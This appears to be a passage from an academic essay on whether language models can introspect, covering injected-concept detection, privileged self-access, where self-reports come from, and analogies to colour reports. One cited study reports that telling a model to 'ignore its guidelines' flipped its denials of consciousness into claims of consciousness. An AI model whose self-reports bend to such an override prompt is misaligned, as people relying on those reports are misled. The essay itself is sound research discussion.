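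Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from an ordinary prompt that pushes them towards a concept. Four open models often couldn't, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues add that detecting injections wouldn't be enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed some threshold, and might be very accurate without representing its activations as its own.

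They also require *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for such access in 21 open models. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. If the model had privileged access, its answers should have predicted its own probabilities better.

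*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports a similar result for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. This counts against introspection only on a strict definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) defends a looser definition, under which a self-report has to reflect the model's internal activity at the time but doesn't require special access.

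### Where self-reports come from

Anyone using a model's statements about itself as evidence also has to consider where those statements came from. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements in small open models whose training texts are public. One of them, a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 answers.

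The denials have an identifiable source. The phrase "as an AI language model" doesn't occur at all in the 383 billion tokens of one large collection of training text, but it occurs about 2,700 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers use to turn a model into an assistant. Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the affirmations are evidence about consciousness, and proposes three necessary conditions for accepting a self-report as evidence:

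1. *Frame invariance*: the content stays the same when the wording or framing of the question changes, even if the question presupposes the opposite.
2. *Self-specificity*: "I" refers to the system that produces the report, under every framing.
3. *Provenance*: either no stage of training made this form of words the model's default, or the report depends on an internal state. In that case, researchers must be able to identify the state without relying on reports of that kind, and changing it must change the report.

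### What carries over to colour

Most of Lindsey's criteria have a counterpart for colour.

| Criterion | "I'm thinking about blue" | "The strawberry is blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model is in that state | The strawberry is blue |
| Grounding | A different state would change the description | A different colour would change the answer |
| Internality | The model didn't read the answer in its own output | The model didn't copy the answer from earlier text |
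| Representing the state as its own | Required | Not required |

Accuracy corresponds to the reliability test, while grounding and internality correspond to the source test. The last criterion doesn't apply to colour reports because they aren't about the model. A child can report that a ball is red without having any idea that they have inner states.

Frame invariance applies well to language models. If a model calls a strawberry blue, it should still call it blue when a user asks, "Why is this strawberry so red?" Asking about "most" strawberries instead of "this" one isn't a change of framing, because the two questions have different right answers.

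As a counterpart to self-specificity, the answer must also be about the right object. Models can fail at this in crowded pictures. Savietto and colleagues asked models whether a picture of up to 40 shapes contained a particular one, such as a purple heart. The models made more mistakes when the picture contained shapes with similar internal vectors, such as a purple star and a blue heart. They sometimes answered "yes" when there was no purple heart. The picture did contain purple, so in a sense the answer came from the colour shown, but that colour belonged to a different shape.

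Colour answers can't meet the first option for provenance, since developers deliberately train models to produce "blue" for blue things. They have to meet the second option, which is easier for them than for statements about consciousness because a strawberry's colour is outside the model. Anyone can measure it, and researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes.

Experiments on activations still need to identify the state independently of the model's answers. Suppose we built a steering vector from the difference between runs in which a model answered "blue" and runs in which it answered "red". The vector might contain only the tendency to produce one word instead of the other. Šekrst makes this objection to a vector that other researchers built from a model's statements about consciousness. The objection doesn't apply to the colour directions that Savietto and colleagues took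 from averages, because those come from pictures of shapes, not from the model's answers.

Tests of colour recognition should not require privileged access. Jim could correct John about the tie because they could both look at it, and nobody could challenge a colour report that only the speaker could check. Even the self-knowledge test doesn't require privileged access, since John learned about the electric light from Jim and by taking the tie outside. So Song and colleagues' result doesn't show that models would fail that test for colour.

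The result matters more for "it looks green to me", but only if such a sentence reports an experience. McDowell and deVries think it does, but Brandom denies this.

A single experiment could distinguish the two kinds of report. After swapping red for blue, we could ask a model what colour the rose is and whether anything unusual is happening in its processing. If it answered "The rose is blue" and "Something seems to be interfering", the first answer would be a mistake about the rose and the second a true statement about the model. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, a model might detect the interference without being able to report that it involved colour. It might still withhold its answer because of the interference, as John did in the shop.

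### Whether a mechanism can show that something is a claim

Someone who shares Sambrotta's view of norms can object that none of these experiments could show that an answer is a claim. Researchers could trace "blue" from the pixels through every layer to the final word. This would explain the answer without showing that the model had committed itself to anything. Similarly, a handwriting expert can find out who signed a contract and how they held the pen, but can't find the obligation to pay by examining the signature.

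This is a good objection to anyone who thinks finding a mechanism for colour would be enough. But the mechanism still matters, because what people are entitled to claim depends partly on facts about them. If a court learns that a witness was facing the other way, it stops treating "the car was green" as an eyewitness report. Similarly, if an experiment shows that a model would have answered "red" whatever colour the strawberry was, its answer isn't a report of the colour, even if people are willing to hold the model responsible for it.

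Šekrst replies to a related objection, that machines can't give testimony at all, by pointing out that none of the three conditions requires the speaker to be human. A follower of Brandom wouldn't be satisfied, because on that view a model could meet every condition and still not be making claims. But people deciding whether to hold a model to its colour answers would have good reason to ask for this sort of evidence first, even though it wouldn't settle the decision by itself.
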